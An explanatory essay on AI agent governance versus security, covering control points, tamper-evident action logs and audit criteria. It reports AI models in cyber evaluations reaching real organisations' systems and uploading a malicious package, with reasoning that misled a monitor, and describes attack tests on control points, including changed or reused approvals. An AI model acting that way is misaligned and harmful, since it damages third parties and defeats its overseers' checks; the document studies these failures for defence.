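# Is governing AI agents a separate discipline or a result of securing them properly?

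## Security, governance and what "distinct" could mean

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with little or no human direction at each step. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists writing and debugging code, managing email and calendars, and shopping among the things agents can do today. They can work for hours on their own. A company that uses agents for such work has to stop them from taking unauthorised actions, and it has to be able to explain afterwards what they did and who is responsible. People in the field tend to call the first task "security" and the second "governance". They disagree about whether governance needs its own experts, methods and software, or whether a company that secures its agents properly has thereby governed them.

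### How an agent acts

Every agent contains a model, usually a large language model (LLM), which on its own can only take in text and produce text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open AI models, describes the parts around the model. When the model needs other software to do something, such as query a database or send an email, it writes a request called a tool call. The harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, runs the request and passes the result back to the model as text. The model then writes its next request, and the loop continues until the harness ends it.

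The vocabulary is not settled. Some engineers reserve "harness" for the running loop and call the model's instructions and tool descriptions its "scaffolding", while others use either word for everything except the model. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools. The request covers only systems whose actions can cause persistent changes outside the system itself. That condition matters more for governance than the naming does. The model never accesses a customer database directly. It outputs a request that other software carries out, so a company can place a check between the request and its effect.

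When AI acts rather than just producing text, its mistakes can take effect before a person has a chance to catch them. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber-security agencies from five countries describe generative AI as making content for a person to use or act on, and agentic AI as acting without needing that person. *AI agent governance*, from the identity software vendor Okta, separates "output risk" (biased, unsafe or inaccurate content) from "action risk" (unauthorised transactions and changes to records), and warns that an action may be complete before anyone reads the logs. An agent's statement that it has done something is also poor evidence that it has. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of a booking agent that says it has booked a flight, where success depends on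 whether the reservation exists in the database.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe an ordinary case that can be used to test each later argument. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. A day later the recipient complains that the email contained details the company should have kept private. Drafting the email only produced text, and if the agent had stopped there, the employee might have read the draft and caught the problem. Reading the records, querying the service and sending the email were tool calls. The query and the email both went outside the company, so the query may have disclosed private details too. The company now has to find out what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Nian and colleagues think most agent systems in use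 today don't allow a confident answer to those questions.

### What the two words cover

Security means keeping an agent's actions within authorised limits despite attack or error. Governance means deciding what those limits are, assigning responsibility, checking that the agent complied, and correcting failures. In the email case, security covers stopping the agent from sending customer data to the wrong person, whether because of a malicious instruction hidden in the outside service's reply or a mistake by the model. Governance covers deciding beforehand whether to let an agent write to customers at all, naming someone who answers for it, investigating after the complaint, and making any resulting changes. This meaning of governance is close to the general definition in NIST's *CSF 2.0 Webinar Series*, which is determining an enterprise's objectives, setting direction to achieve them, and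 monitoring performance to adjust strategy.

Published usage is much looser. Zenity sells security for agents, and its *Governance and Security Are Different Problems* assigns accountability, acceptable use and risk management to governance, and visibility, control and enforcement to security. Okta defines agent governance as "a set of identity, authorization, monitoring, and policy controls". Nearly everything in Okta's definition of governance would fall under security in Zenity's. A company that installed access controls for its agents could report that it had governance under Okta's definition, but under Zenity's it would still need a governance programme. Each definition also favours the product its publisher sells, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

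Standards bodies don't separate governance from security cleanly either. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (2024), a voluntary guide to managing cyber risk, divides cybersecurity into six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. This makes governance part of security, but the other five functions depend on it rather than produce it. Govern covers strategy, roles, policy and oversight, and NIST draws it at the centre of the framework's wheel because it informs how an organisation carries out the rest. The six cyber-security agencies include both security controls and broader policy under "Governance". They call for a policy decision on each action at runtime, which almost anyone would class as a security control, and for policies that settle legal accountability, which no control can settle.

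Some of the disagreement among researchers also comes from how they define security. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a system that intercepts an agent's actions and decides whether each one should go ahead. It describes conventional security as mainly a defence against unauthorised access, privilege escalation, data compromise and malicious code. Its own system falls outside that description, so it calls the system a "distinct system concern". *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) starts from the same observation, that a permitted agent can still do the wrong thing, but concludes that the definition of security is changing, from data crossing a boundary to action taken under delegated authority. That definition places checks on an agent's actions within security. Defining security to cover actions as well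 as access removes this part of the disagreement.

### Four claims in one word

Fixing the definitions still leaves more than one dispute, because somebody who calls agent governance "a distinct discipline" may be making any of four claims:

- Governing agents raises distinct questions, which security work does not ask. Whether an agent should write to customers in the first place is a candidate.
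- It needs distinct technical mechanisms. A check that takes account of everything the agent has done so far, where ordinary access control looks at one request, would be an example.
- It needs a distinct software stack, meaning governance products that run beside the security tools and keep records of their own.
- It needs distinct staff and authority: people outside the security team who can refuse a deployment or order the company to withdraw it.

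None of these claims implies the others. Financial auditors ask their own questions and report to different people from the bookkeepers, but both work from one ledger, so staff can be distinct when records are not. A new mechanism need not require new staff. Encryption rests on mathematics that little else in a company's systems uses, yet hardly any company has an encryption department. A new mechanism need not require a new product either, since a vendor can add it to an existing one.

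Zenity's own writing shows how easily the claims can be confused. Zenity insists that governance and security are different problems, but elsewhere calls it a mistake to treat agent governance as "a completely separate workstream", cut off from a company's existing governance. These positions are compatible because the first is about the questions involved and the second is about how a company organises the work. One could also think that agents need new mechanisms and that the existing security team should run them, or that existing tools suffice and someone independent should read their output.

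### Three views

The by-product view holds that governance of agents follows from securing them properly and needs no discipline of its own. The software vendor Arcade comes close to stating this outright, describing governance as "a runtime contract enforced at the exact millisecond of every tool call", together with an unalterable trail that an auditor can replay. Arcade dismisses policy documents, spreadsheets and logs assembled after a breach as mere documentation. This is sales language, but the argument behind it is serious, because a policy document can leave "appropriate use of customer data" vague for years, whereas whoever writes a rule that must allow, block or escalate an email has to decide what the phrase means. *AI Agent Governance Part 2* (Collard, 2026) reports a similar position from the writer Camille Stewart Gloster, who holds that governance in an agentic environment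 exists only where it can intervene in decisions as they happen. Yet Gloster's framework also includes "authority design", the work of defining what agents may do, which is hard to present as a by-product of enforcement.

The separate-discipline view holds that governing agents poses problems security cannot solve. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents differ in kind from ordinary software. An agent preparing a quarterly report may read a customer system, open financial databases, fetch competitors' data from the web and email the result. It chooses each step as it goes, and each step has its own compliance implications. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) adds that companies built their identity systems and audit logs for human users they onboard and services they provision, whereas an agent may exist for a single task, and nobody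 can list its actions in advance by reading its code. Forrester's *Does Your 'Agent Governance' End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* warns that actions which are each permitted can add up to something forbidden.

How strongly this counts against the by-product view depends on the remedy. *Five Primitives* defines governance by the question "may it do this", answered before the action takes effect. That describes a control point, a component outside the agent's reach that checks a proposed action and allows, blocks or escalates it. A defender of the by-product view would count it as good security. Trend Micro, a security company, gives the example of an employee who asks a calendar agent to invite Mary to tomorrow's meeting. The agent replaces the whole guest list with Mary and sends everyone else a cancellation. The credentials are valid, and the log attributes the change to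 the employee. Trend Micro concludes that companies need a "discipline" of agentic governance, but its remedy is a better security rule, which narrows the agent's permissions so that it can add a guest but not bulk-delete meetings. Cases like this are a strong argument for finer controls than most companies have, but they don't show who should write and run those controls.

The extension view is that existing security, risk and compliance functions can govern agents once their tools are adapted. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies want organisations to handle the security of agents within established cyber-security frameworks and not as a "separate or standalone discipline". They reason that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems and face many of the same threats. This recommendation is about AI security, though the agencies expect the same arrangement to produce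 consistent governance. They also concede that governance mechanisms designed for human actors do not always translate to agents, so adapting them will take work. Zenity also favours extension, but its concern is with governance. It warns of duplicated controls and fragmented oversight, and complains that engineering or security teams often run agent governance without enough contact with the company's wider governance. Those who favour extension therefore agree that agents need no new department, but differ over which existing one should lead. Unlike those who see governance as a by-product of security, they still regard it as a job that somebody has to do.

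### The by-product argument, premise by premise

Stated loosely, the by-product view is hard to test, because any failure can count as security that somebody did badly. It becomes testable as an argument with five premises:

1. Every consequential action an agent takes can pass through an independent check before it happens.
2. That check produces a trustworthy action record, the stored account of who asked for the action, under what authority, which rule applied, what the check decided and what happened.
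3. The action record is sufficient for an audit.
4. Rules that apply to one action at a time can express what the organisation cares about.
5. Nothing else remains for governance to do.

If all five hold, an organisation that routes its agents' actions through such a check, an arrangement known as mediated execution, has governed them. For the argument to hold in the email case, the agent must have had no way to read the records, query the service or send the message without going through the control point. The entries for those three calls must be genuine and detailed enough for a compliance officer to answer the company's questions from them. There must also have been a rule that separates this message from an acceptable one and can be applied to one email at a time. Finally, once the compliance officer has closed the file, there must be nothing left for anyone to decide.

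Premise 1 is about what companies can do, so surveys of neglected systems do not refute it. Nian and colleagues found that most current systems could not account for the email, which shows how far practice lags. A defender of the by-product view can accept this finding and reply that those companies have not secured their agents properly. An action that no check could intercept would be a counterexample to the premise. Experiments could also test Premises 2 and 3, on whether the record is trustworthy and sufficient. Nian and colleagues support part of the argument here. They find that enforcement at runtime is the only stage that can both observe live actions and create protected evidence of them, but they deny that enforcement is enough by itself for a full audit.

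The consequences would differ depending on which premise failed. If agents can take consequential actions outside the check, the record will omit those actions, and the case for by-product governance fails for them. A failure of premise 4 would matter less, because although the company would need a mechanism that covers more than the single action, the same team might be able to run it at the same control point. Premise 5 concerns staffing. If it were false, security and governance could still share all their software, and the by-product view would then be wrong about whom to employ but still right about what to buy.

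Premise 5 is also the least technical of the five, and published standards already give reason to doubt it. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) observes that the AI governance standards from NIST and the international standards body ISO emphasise management processes, impact assessment and organisational accountability over executable rules. It argues that organisations need a disciplined way to decide which requirements to enforce at runtime, which to meet in the design, which to pass to a human and which to handle as assurance. Those decisions come before any rule reaches the control point. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites a control from AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, that requires companies to "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions". A control point can prevent those actions once somebody has decided which actions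 are unauthorised.

Suppose the record of the email is complete and shows that the agent broke no rule. The employee was entitled to see the data, and the recipient was an approved contact. The agent passes the audit, but an outsider still has information the company never meant to share. A defender of the by-product view can reply that revising a bad rule after an incident is everyday security work, like a network team changing its firewall settings. An opponent can answer that the network team never had the authority to decide what a company may tell outsiders about its customers.

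## Mediated execution and the record it leaves

Premises 1 and 2 are engineering claims that every consequential action can pass through an independent check and that the check leaves a trustworthy record. Computer scientists worked out most of what this requires decades before anyone built an AI agent, and researchers and companies borrowed heavily from that work in the designs they published in 2026.

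### The reference monitor and its descendants

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out what an expert panel thought this would take. The panel worried most about malicious users with legitimate access, because defences around a system do not stop someone inside it. Agents raise the same worry, since an agent that follows a malicious instruction does so with valid credentials.

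The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Somebody outside the system supplies the list, so the monitor enforces decisions about access without making them. Anderson set three requirements. The monitor must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it on every attempt, and it must be small enough to test completely, because otherwise nobody has grounds to believe it always works. GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time, met none of them. The machine confined each user's program to its own area of memory but suspended that check while the operating system worked on the user's behalf. GCOS III still failed if the whole operating system counted as the monitor, because it ran to at least 200,000 instructions and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

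Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, generalised the requirement that the check always run into the principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. They also discussed compromise recording, in which reliable evidence of a breach can sometimes replace more elaborate measures to prevent one. They doubted that this worked well for computers, because an attacker who controls a system can also alter the records inside it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* applies both principles to agents. It extends mediation from single accesses to seven points in an agent's working loop, starting when the agent forms a plan, and it makes evidence a main product of the design, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder treated it as a fallback.

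The closest precedent for the by-product view is David Clark and David Wilson's 1987 paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care more about preventing fraud and error than about secrecy, so staff should be able to change important data only through approved procedures. For example, a clerk cannot edit an account balance directly but can run a procedure that posts a payment. Each procedure must also write enough to an append-only log (one that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones) for someone to reconstruct the operation, so the software that changes the data also produces the evidence.

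But Clark and Wilson did not think software could manage this alone. They separated the rules a computer can enforce from the rules a person has to certify, and they put the logging requirement in the second group, so someone has to check that each procedure logs enough. They also barred whoever certifies a procedure from running it. So even in this early version, the record is a by-product of the transaction only after a person with no stake in the transaction has checked the design.

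### An email at the control point

Suppose the company in the email case requires a manager to approve any message that draws on customer records and goes to an outsider. The agent has read the records and queried the outside service, and both calls went through the control point. It now writes a tool call to send the email, giving the recipient, subject and text.

The control point has to intercept that request before the mail server receives it. Developers place the interception at different depths. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) modifies the software library that connects the agent's program to its model, so that the library holds each tool call until a separate server has evaluated it. *Governed MCP* (2026) moves the check into the kernel, the core of the operating system. *AgentBouncer* (2026) works below the level of the tool call, checking the requests a running tool makes to the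 operating system and the network. If the email tool also tried to open an unrelated file, the attempt could fail with a permission error.

Interception at a lower level is harder for an agent to bypass, but it reveals less about what an action means. A network request is a string of bytes, without the name and labelled arguments of a tool call. *AgentBouncer* adds context by giving the checker the tool's description and the model's last response along with each request. It also uses a language model to judge some requests, which makes it harder to meet the requirement that people be able to test the whole mechanism.

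Next, the control point establishes who is making the request and on whose behalf. The delegation chain runs from the employee to the agent. Under the rule in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture*, the agent has only the permissions that every member of the chain holds. If the employee may write to any customer but the agent may write only to approved contacts, the email can go only to an approved contact. Adding another agent to the chain could reduce these permissions further but never expand them.

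The control point then checks the request against the current policy. The recipient is outside the company and the agent has read customer records, so the rule about managers applies and the verdict is "escalate". In Aegis, the agent stops completely while a reviewer looks at the tool's name, the full arguments and the reasons for the flag. The reviewer has five minutes before the request times out.

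An approval is only useful if it covers exactly what the system will do. Testing in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) revealed two ways an approval can fall short of this. In an early version of the system, the approval covered the agent's description of an action but not the content that would run, so the content could change after a person had agreed to it. A later version tied the approval to the exact bytes. Agents could also sometimes use one approval twice. The system blocked 77.8% of these attempts at first, and all of them once each approval expired on use. In the email example, the manager's approval must therefore cover the specific text and recipient, and be valid for only one send.

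Once the manager approves, the control point allows the email. Before forwarding the request, it writes an entry that records the employee, the agent, the rule and its version, the manager, the verdict and the exact message. The mail server sends the message and returns a confirmation. The control point then records the result in a second entry and signs both entries. If the manager overlooked the private details, the company has evidence of who approved the email and what that person was shown.

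### Why "allowed" does not mean "done"

The control point writes the log entry before it sends the email. If it sent the email first and crashed before writing the entry, the company would have no record of an email it had sent to a stranger. If it crashes after writing the entry, the email may never have gone out, but the company can check the mail server to find out. Databases have long used the same order, called write-ahead logging, for the same reason.

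Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, turn this into a formal assumption. For every lasting change or outside effect *m* within the system's boundary, there must be a recorded event *e* such that

Seal(*e*) < Commit(*m*)

which means that the recorder finishes sealing the event before the effect becomes final. It follows that if the log is full or unreachable, the control point has to refuse the action. A company that adopts the rule therefore accepts that a failure of its logging system will stop its agents from working. Many companies let ordinary software carry on when logging fails, so this is a real cost.

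An entry that ends at "allowed" records only the decision. The mail server might still reject the message, deliver it to two of three recipients, or fail to reply. If it doesn't reply, retrying could send the email twice, and giving up could leave it unsent. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) requires a final step called outcome closure, in which the system attaches the result and the supporting evidence to the original decision. That result should come from the mail server rather than the agent.

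Rhodes and Kang also require that no effect follow a denial in the same branch of the record. If the control point refuses the email and the record later shows an email sent based on that refused request, their validator rejects the whole execution. They classify an unrecorded effect as a failure of completeness, which the validator can't detect by checking the existing entries.

### Hash chains and signatures

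Writing an entry in time does not prevent someone from changing it later. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same one. Each entry's fingerprint covers the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)

Here e_i is the i-th entry, h_i is its stored fingerprint, and || means that the two pieces are joined end to end. The email case needs three entries, leaving out results for simplicity, and a fixed starting value h_0:

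- h_1 = H(h_0 || e_1), where e_1 records the reading of the customer records.
- h_2 = H(h_1 || e_2), where e_2 records the query to the outside service.
- h_3 = H(h_2 || e_3), where e_3 records the email.

Suppose an administrator later edits e_2 to hide which customer details went to the outside service. An auditor who recomputes H(h_1 || e_2) gets a value different from the stored h_2. If the administrator replaces h_2 as well, the stored h_3 no longer matches, because it was computed from the old h_2. Deleting e_2 or swapping it with e_3 causes the same kind of mismatch.

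If the administrator deletes e_3 and h_3, the two remaining entries still form a valid chain, with no sign that an email went out. An administrator who can rewrite the whole file could also edit e_2 and recompute the fingerprints from h_2 onward. Someone outside the company's control, such as an external auditor, can detect either change if they already hold a copy of h_3, because the chain will end too early or in the wrong value. This protects only the entries recorded up to the last copy, so a company that deposits a fingerprint once a day could still lose most of a day's entries without anyone noticing.

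Aegis also digitally signs each entry with a secret key, so somebody without the key cannot forge a new entry or recompute the chain convincingly. Nian and colleagues rank records on a four-step scale of strength (no protection, append-only, hash-chained, signed) and place Aegis at the top. However, signatures do not help detect a shortened chain, because the remaining entries still carry valid signatures.

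A signed entry can still be false. If the company's directory wrongly lists the recipient as an approved contact, the control point will record "approved contact" and sign it. If the agent gives "customer asked for this" as its reason for writing and the control point copies that into the entry, the signature proves only that the agent gave that reason. An auditor therefore has to know where each part of an entry came from. The entry is good evidence of the message's text and the time of the request, because the control point observed both directly, but it copied the agent's reason without checking it.

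A log can lose entries even without an attacker. Jing measured the losses when several processes wrote to the same append-only log at once. With two writers, 9.66% of records disappeared without warning, and with eight writers, 31.32% did. This was a defect in one implementation, and engineers know how to make simultaneous writes safe. But a company with many agents will have many writers, and if nobody has tested the log under load, people could mistake an incomplete log for a complete one.

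### What the tests measured

Yuan and colleagues published one of the clearest tests of a working control point, a system called Aegis. It supports 14 frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. Aegis searches the arguments of each tool call for 22 suspicious patterns and then applies the company's policies. It blocked all 48 attacks before they took effect and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds. A language model usually takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay.

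The test was small, and the people who ran it had built the system and chosen the attacks. Nian and colleagues use the same figures to argue that such control points are practical, but two of them also wrote the Aegis paper, so this is not independent confirmation. Twenty-two of the 48 attacks were database or prompt injections, only two involved sending data out of the company, and the published breakdown has no category for leaks of personal data. The result is therefore very little evidence about the email case.

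Pattern detection can also perform much worse. The pattern filter in *Governed MCP*, one of six layers, caught roughly 13 of 50 adversarial prompts on its own. The two tests used different material, so their results don't show which system is better, but they do suggest that a perfect score on a curated list depends as much on the list as on the filter. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis may miss attacks that differ from known ones.

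At a false positive rate of 1.2%, agents making 10,000 harmless calls a day would set off 120 false alarms, and a reviewer who spent two minutes on each would need four hours. That rate comes from only six errors in 500 calls, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.55% to 2.6%, or 55 to 260 false alarms a day. All six errors came from one kind of legitimate database query, and a company could probably remove them with a single exception. Its own agents would still produce other false alarms that the 500 test calls could not have revealed. A reviewer who sees a hundred false alarms a day may start approving everything, and the approvals in the record would then be little evidence that anyone had checked the calls.

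Jing, an independent researcher, ran a harder test with 313 cases. When agents acted without any control, 98.3% of attacks succeeded. The full system cut this to 7.7%. A large part of the improvement came from the operating system's sandbox, which restricts what a program can touch regardless of the policy. Without the sandbox, 30.8% of attacks succeeded. The full system also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. Most of these results come from a model of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real one, 7.6% succeeded, which is almost the same overall rate, but the model and the real sandbox often gave different results for individual cases.

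Jing also tested a simpler alternative, which was to instruct the model to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Three language models given this instruction permitted 78.1% of dangerous operations overall, and repeated runs of the same case often produced different answers. These results support premise 1's requirement that the check be independent of the agent.

These success rates measure prevention, not the evidence that premise 2 is about. A control point that wrongly allows an attack still records the action, the rule it applied and its mistaken verdict, so one that missed one attack in thirteen could still leave a good record of every attack it missed. The record is unreliable only when the action does something other than what the entry describes, as when the content changes after approval. The bytes that ran therefore matter much more than the description of them.

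Keeping such a record adds too little delay to be a serious objection, and human approval is the only slow step. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) timed a policy check together with its log entry at 23.7 microseconds on average. Writing the entry took 23.6 of those microseconds, but the total is still far too short for anyone to notice. Rhodes and Kang measured about 2.7 milliseconds for their more elaborate proofs on a simple task.

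### Four kinds of evidence

Designs published in 2026 differ mainly in what they let an outsider verify. The receipts in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* bind an action to the delegation behind it, the exact version of the owner's rules and the terms the receiving site has declared for that kind of action. Both the agent and the control point sign them. An auditor can later fetch the same versions, repeat the evaluation and check whether the verdict follows. This helps when a company has changed its policy since the incident, because the auditor doesn't have to guess which rules applied. But the system produces the receipt right after evaluating the request, so it is better evidence of why the company allowed an email than of whether the email arrived.

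Wang's action certificates follow an action through to its outcome and record how much control the company had over it. A certificate distinguishes an approval that could have stopped the action from one that somebody logged afterwards. It also grades the interception as strong for a check built into the agent's own software, moderate for a gateway between systems, and weak for a feed of results from someone else's platform. The grading matters for premise 1 because a company that rents agents on an outside platform may receive only reports of what they have done, in which case it cannot check their actions beforehand. A defender of the by-product view would have to reply that the company should not use such a platform for anything consequential.

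One of Wang's experiments also counts against a simple reading of premise 2. Wang ran 96 traces across four kinds of agent platform, removing parts of the system one at a time. Without the component that protects the integrity of the evidence, the decisions about which actions to allow stayed the same, but the proofs became unstable. So a control point can keep making correct decisions after its record has become unreliable, and a company that watched only the decisions would not notice. Designers have to build the control point to produce good evidence as well as correct decisions.

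Proof of execution, the design by Rhodes and Kang, is the most ambitious. It bundles the agent's authorisation, the chain of signed events and the information needed to replay the task, including responses from outside services. A validator tests the whole bundle and issues a certificate only if every test passes. An auditor can then replay the task without contacting the outside services, whose answers may have changed since. Rhodes and Kang prove mathematically that a bundle that passes can be wrong only if someone has broken the cryptography or one of their assumptions about the deployment has failed.

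Jing relies on separation of duties. One component drafts an action, another judges it, a third carries it out, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved. The policy and the log are stored where the agent cannot write. The system has 1,635 lines of code and 17 rules, which is about as close as a modern design gets to Anderson's demand for something small enough to test. It still had four defects, all found by running attacks rather than by reviewing the design.

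Jing, Wang, and Rhodes and Kang all tested their own systems, and all but Jing work for companies in the field. Their results show that engineers can build such records, but not yet how the records hold up in a large company over several years.

### No way around the check

All of this depends on agents having no other route to a consequential action. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, states this condition as a contract under which the architecture's guarantee holds if every path by which an agent can act has a correct check, the keys are intact, and the action carried out is identical to the action verified. Goujon, an architect at IBM, presents this as a property of the model and offers no measurements. Yuan and colleagues likewise make no claims about calls an agent makes outside the software they modified.

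Rhodes and Kang suggest meeting the condition by giving credentials only to the component that carries out approved actions. If only that component can log in to the mail server, the server will refuse an agent that contacts it directly, however the agent has been misled. The company no longer has to predict what the agent might try, but it must keep an accurate list of who holds which credentials. A forgotten password in an old configuration file would be enough to let an agent bypass the component.

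Incidents at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, show what can happen when the condition fails without anyone knowing. Anthropic tests its models' hacking abilities by asking them to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open in environments built by an outside partner. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, describes three cases in which models then gained access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic added a fourth in a September assessment. In the case that worried the company most, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it.

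Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, so premise 1 still holds as a claim about what is possible. But neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about the open connection until they went looking. A missing boundary leaves no log of refusals to alert anyone. A company can therefore rely on premise 1 only if somebody has checked that the boundary is there, and the control point's own record isn't enough to check this.

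Better configuration would not remove every such risk, because a barrier that is in place can still be defective. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed that several OpenAI models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Similarly, Saltzer and Schroeder reported in 1975 that deliberate attempts to break into a large number of systems had all succeeded.

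The record of the Claude incidents came from Anthropic's transcripts of what its models write and do in tests, not from the boundary. The transcripts made it possible to reconstruct each case, but for months nobody had read them with this question in mind. The earliest incident dates from January 2026, and the review began on 23 July. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from tests that also had internet access, which included the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. The two affected organisations it had reached by July had not noticed anything themselves.

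The transcripts were also easy to misread, because they reliably showed what the models had done but not why. In July Anthropic reported that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise, as the models had written in their reasoning. By September Anthropic had concluded that this reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated despite plain evidence to the contrary, and it regretted having relied so heavily on the models' own statements. Anthropic also tried out a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event. It missed the case of the malicious package because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated.

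Anthropic says it would have helped to check every route to the internet before the tests began and to watch the logs while they ran. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of activity, so a person watching would have had time to step in. A company with an email agent can similarly compare the control point's entries with the mail server's own list of sent messages. Any message without a matching entry went out by a route that nobody was checking.

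## Auditability and what a record must contain

Even a genuine record can lack evidence an auditor needs to reach a verdict. Premise 3, however, holds that the record a control point leaves is sufficient for an audit. Nian and colleagues explain in detail what "sufficient" would require. They first distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability, the goal, means that somebody can determine whether an agent complied with policy and, if it did not, who was responsible. Auditability means that the system keeps enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is reconstructing events from that evidence. In the email case, the compliance officer who opens a file after the complaint is auditing, but whether the officer can reach a verdict depends on what evidence the company built the system to keep.

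### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian and colleagues write the verdict of an audit as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action under audit, c is the context in which it happened, ν is the finding (the agent complied with a stated policy or violated it), r is the person or component responsible, and σ is whatever protects the record from tampering. Each element depends on a separate condition. To show why, they extend the email case. The agent first tries to send a different email, and a policy check blocks it. The agent then changes the content and tries again, and a human approves the second attempt.

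The condition for s is action recoverability, which concerns what happened. It fails if the log shows that the agent queried the customer database but not which records it asked for or received. Nian and colleagues measure it with two numbers. Action Coverage Rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and Record Fidelity is the average share of necessary fields recorded for those actions. The extended case has five relevant actions: reading the records, querying the service, the blocked attempt, the approval and the final send. If an auditor needs five facts about each action and the log keeps only two of them, the action's name and time, coverage is 5/5 = 1 and fidelity is 2/5 = 0.4. The auditor then has a complete list of the actions but too little detail to reconstruct any of them.

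A log with full details of all five actions can still fail on lifecycle coverage, the condition for c. If nothing links the approved email to the blocked one, the auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or reworded the message to get past the check. Lifecycle Phase Coverage is the share of phases, such as retries and approvals, that an auditor can identify from the record. Gap Burden is the amount of activity in the missing phases. A record that covers nine phases out of ten has a coverage score of 0.9 whether the missing phase lasted one step or a thousand, but its Gap Burden is higher in the second case. Neither measure distinguishes a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might make this distinction possible, but Nian and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

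Policy checkability is the condition for ν. Suppose the company forbids sending customer data to unapproved services, and the record describes the agent's query perfectly but has no field for whether the service was approved. The auditor knows what the agent did and in what order, but not whether it complied. The main measure is the Structural Policy Decidability Rate, the share of the company's machine-checkable rules that an auditor can check using the record. A second measure, Audit Detection Latency, is the time between a violation and when the record makes it possible to detect.

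For r, the auditor needs responsibility attribution, which means recovering the whole delegation chain back to the person who started it. Suppose the employee instructed a planning agent, which passed the job to an email agent, which used a mail tool. If the log shows only the email agent and the tool, the violation may be clear, but nobody can establish whether the employee asked for the private details or the planning agent added them. Attribution Completeness counts only actions whose whole chain can be recovered, so this email scores 0. Attribution Chain Depth is the average number of links recovered, and this email scores 2 out of a possible 4.

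A record could meet all these conditions and still sit in a database table that any administrator can edit. It would then fail on evidence integrity, the condition for σ. Nian and colleagues measure this by how strongly the record is protected, from none to signed, and by how much effort it takes to verify that protection. If a company signs its log only after a complaint arrives, the signature protects the log from then on but is no evidence that nobody changed it before it was signed.

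Under their formal definition, an agent's run is auditable if seven of these measures clear thresholds that the company sets. They offer no guidance on where to set the thresholds, and they have no proof that five conditions are enough. They also count an approval as both an action and a phase, so the boundaries are less clear than the formula suggests. But the conditions are still a useful test of premise 3, because a control point can meet some much more easily than others.

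### Why a bigger log may not help

A structural rule is one that a machine can check from recorded fields, such as "external email needs prior approval". Checked against a log, it has three possible outcomes: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the log cannot decide. Nian and colleagues prove that the third outcome follows whenever a necessary field is missing throughout. Let π be the rule, F_π the set of fields it needs, and S_π the steps whose entries could supply them, including any approval steps. Let F(s; L) be the fields about step s that survive in the log L. Then:

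If some field f in F_π is absent from F(s; L) for every step s in S_π, then π(L) = ⊥

where ⊥ means undecidable. They admit that this is not a deep result, and the proof is little more than the definition of "decidable". Its consequences for anyone designing a log are still considerable.

Suppose a company's log for March holds a million entries with the time, agent, tool, recipient, full text and delivery result of every call, and 40,000 of them are external emails. Checking the approval rule requires the recipient, the time of sending, and an approval with its own time, but the log has no approval field. The log would be identical whether a manager approved all 40,000 emails in advance or nobody approved any, so no analysis of it can show which happened, and more entries of the same kind would not help. If the company has five rules and two of them depend on approvals, its decidability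 rate is 3/5 = 0.6. Adding an approval field raises the rate to 1 for April, but those two rules stay undecidable for March unless the approvals left a trace somewhere else, such as the manager's inbox.

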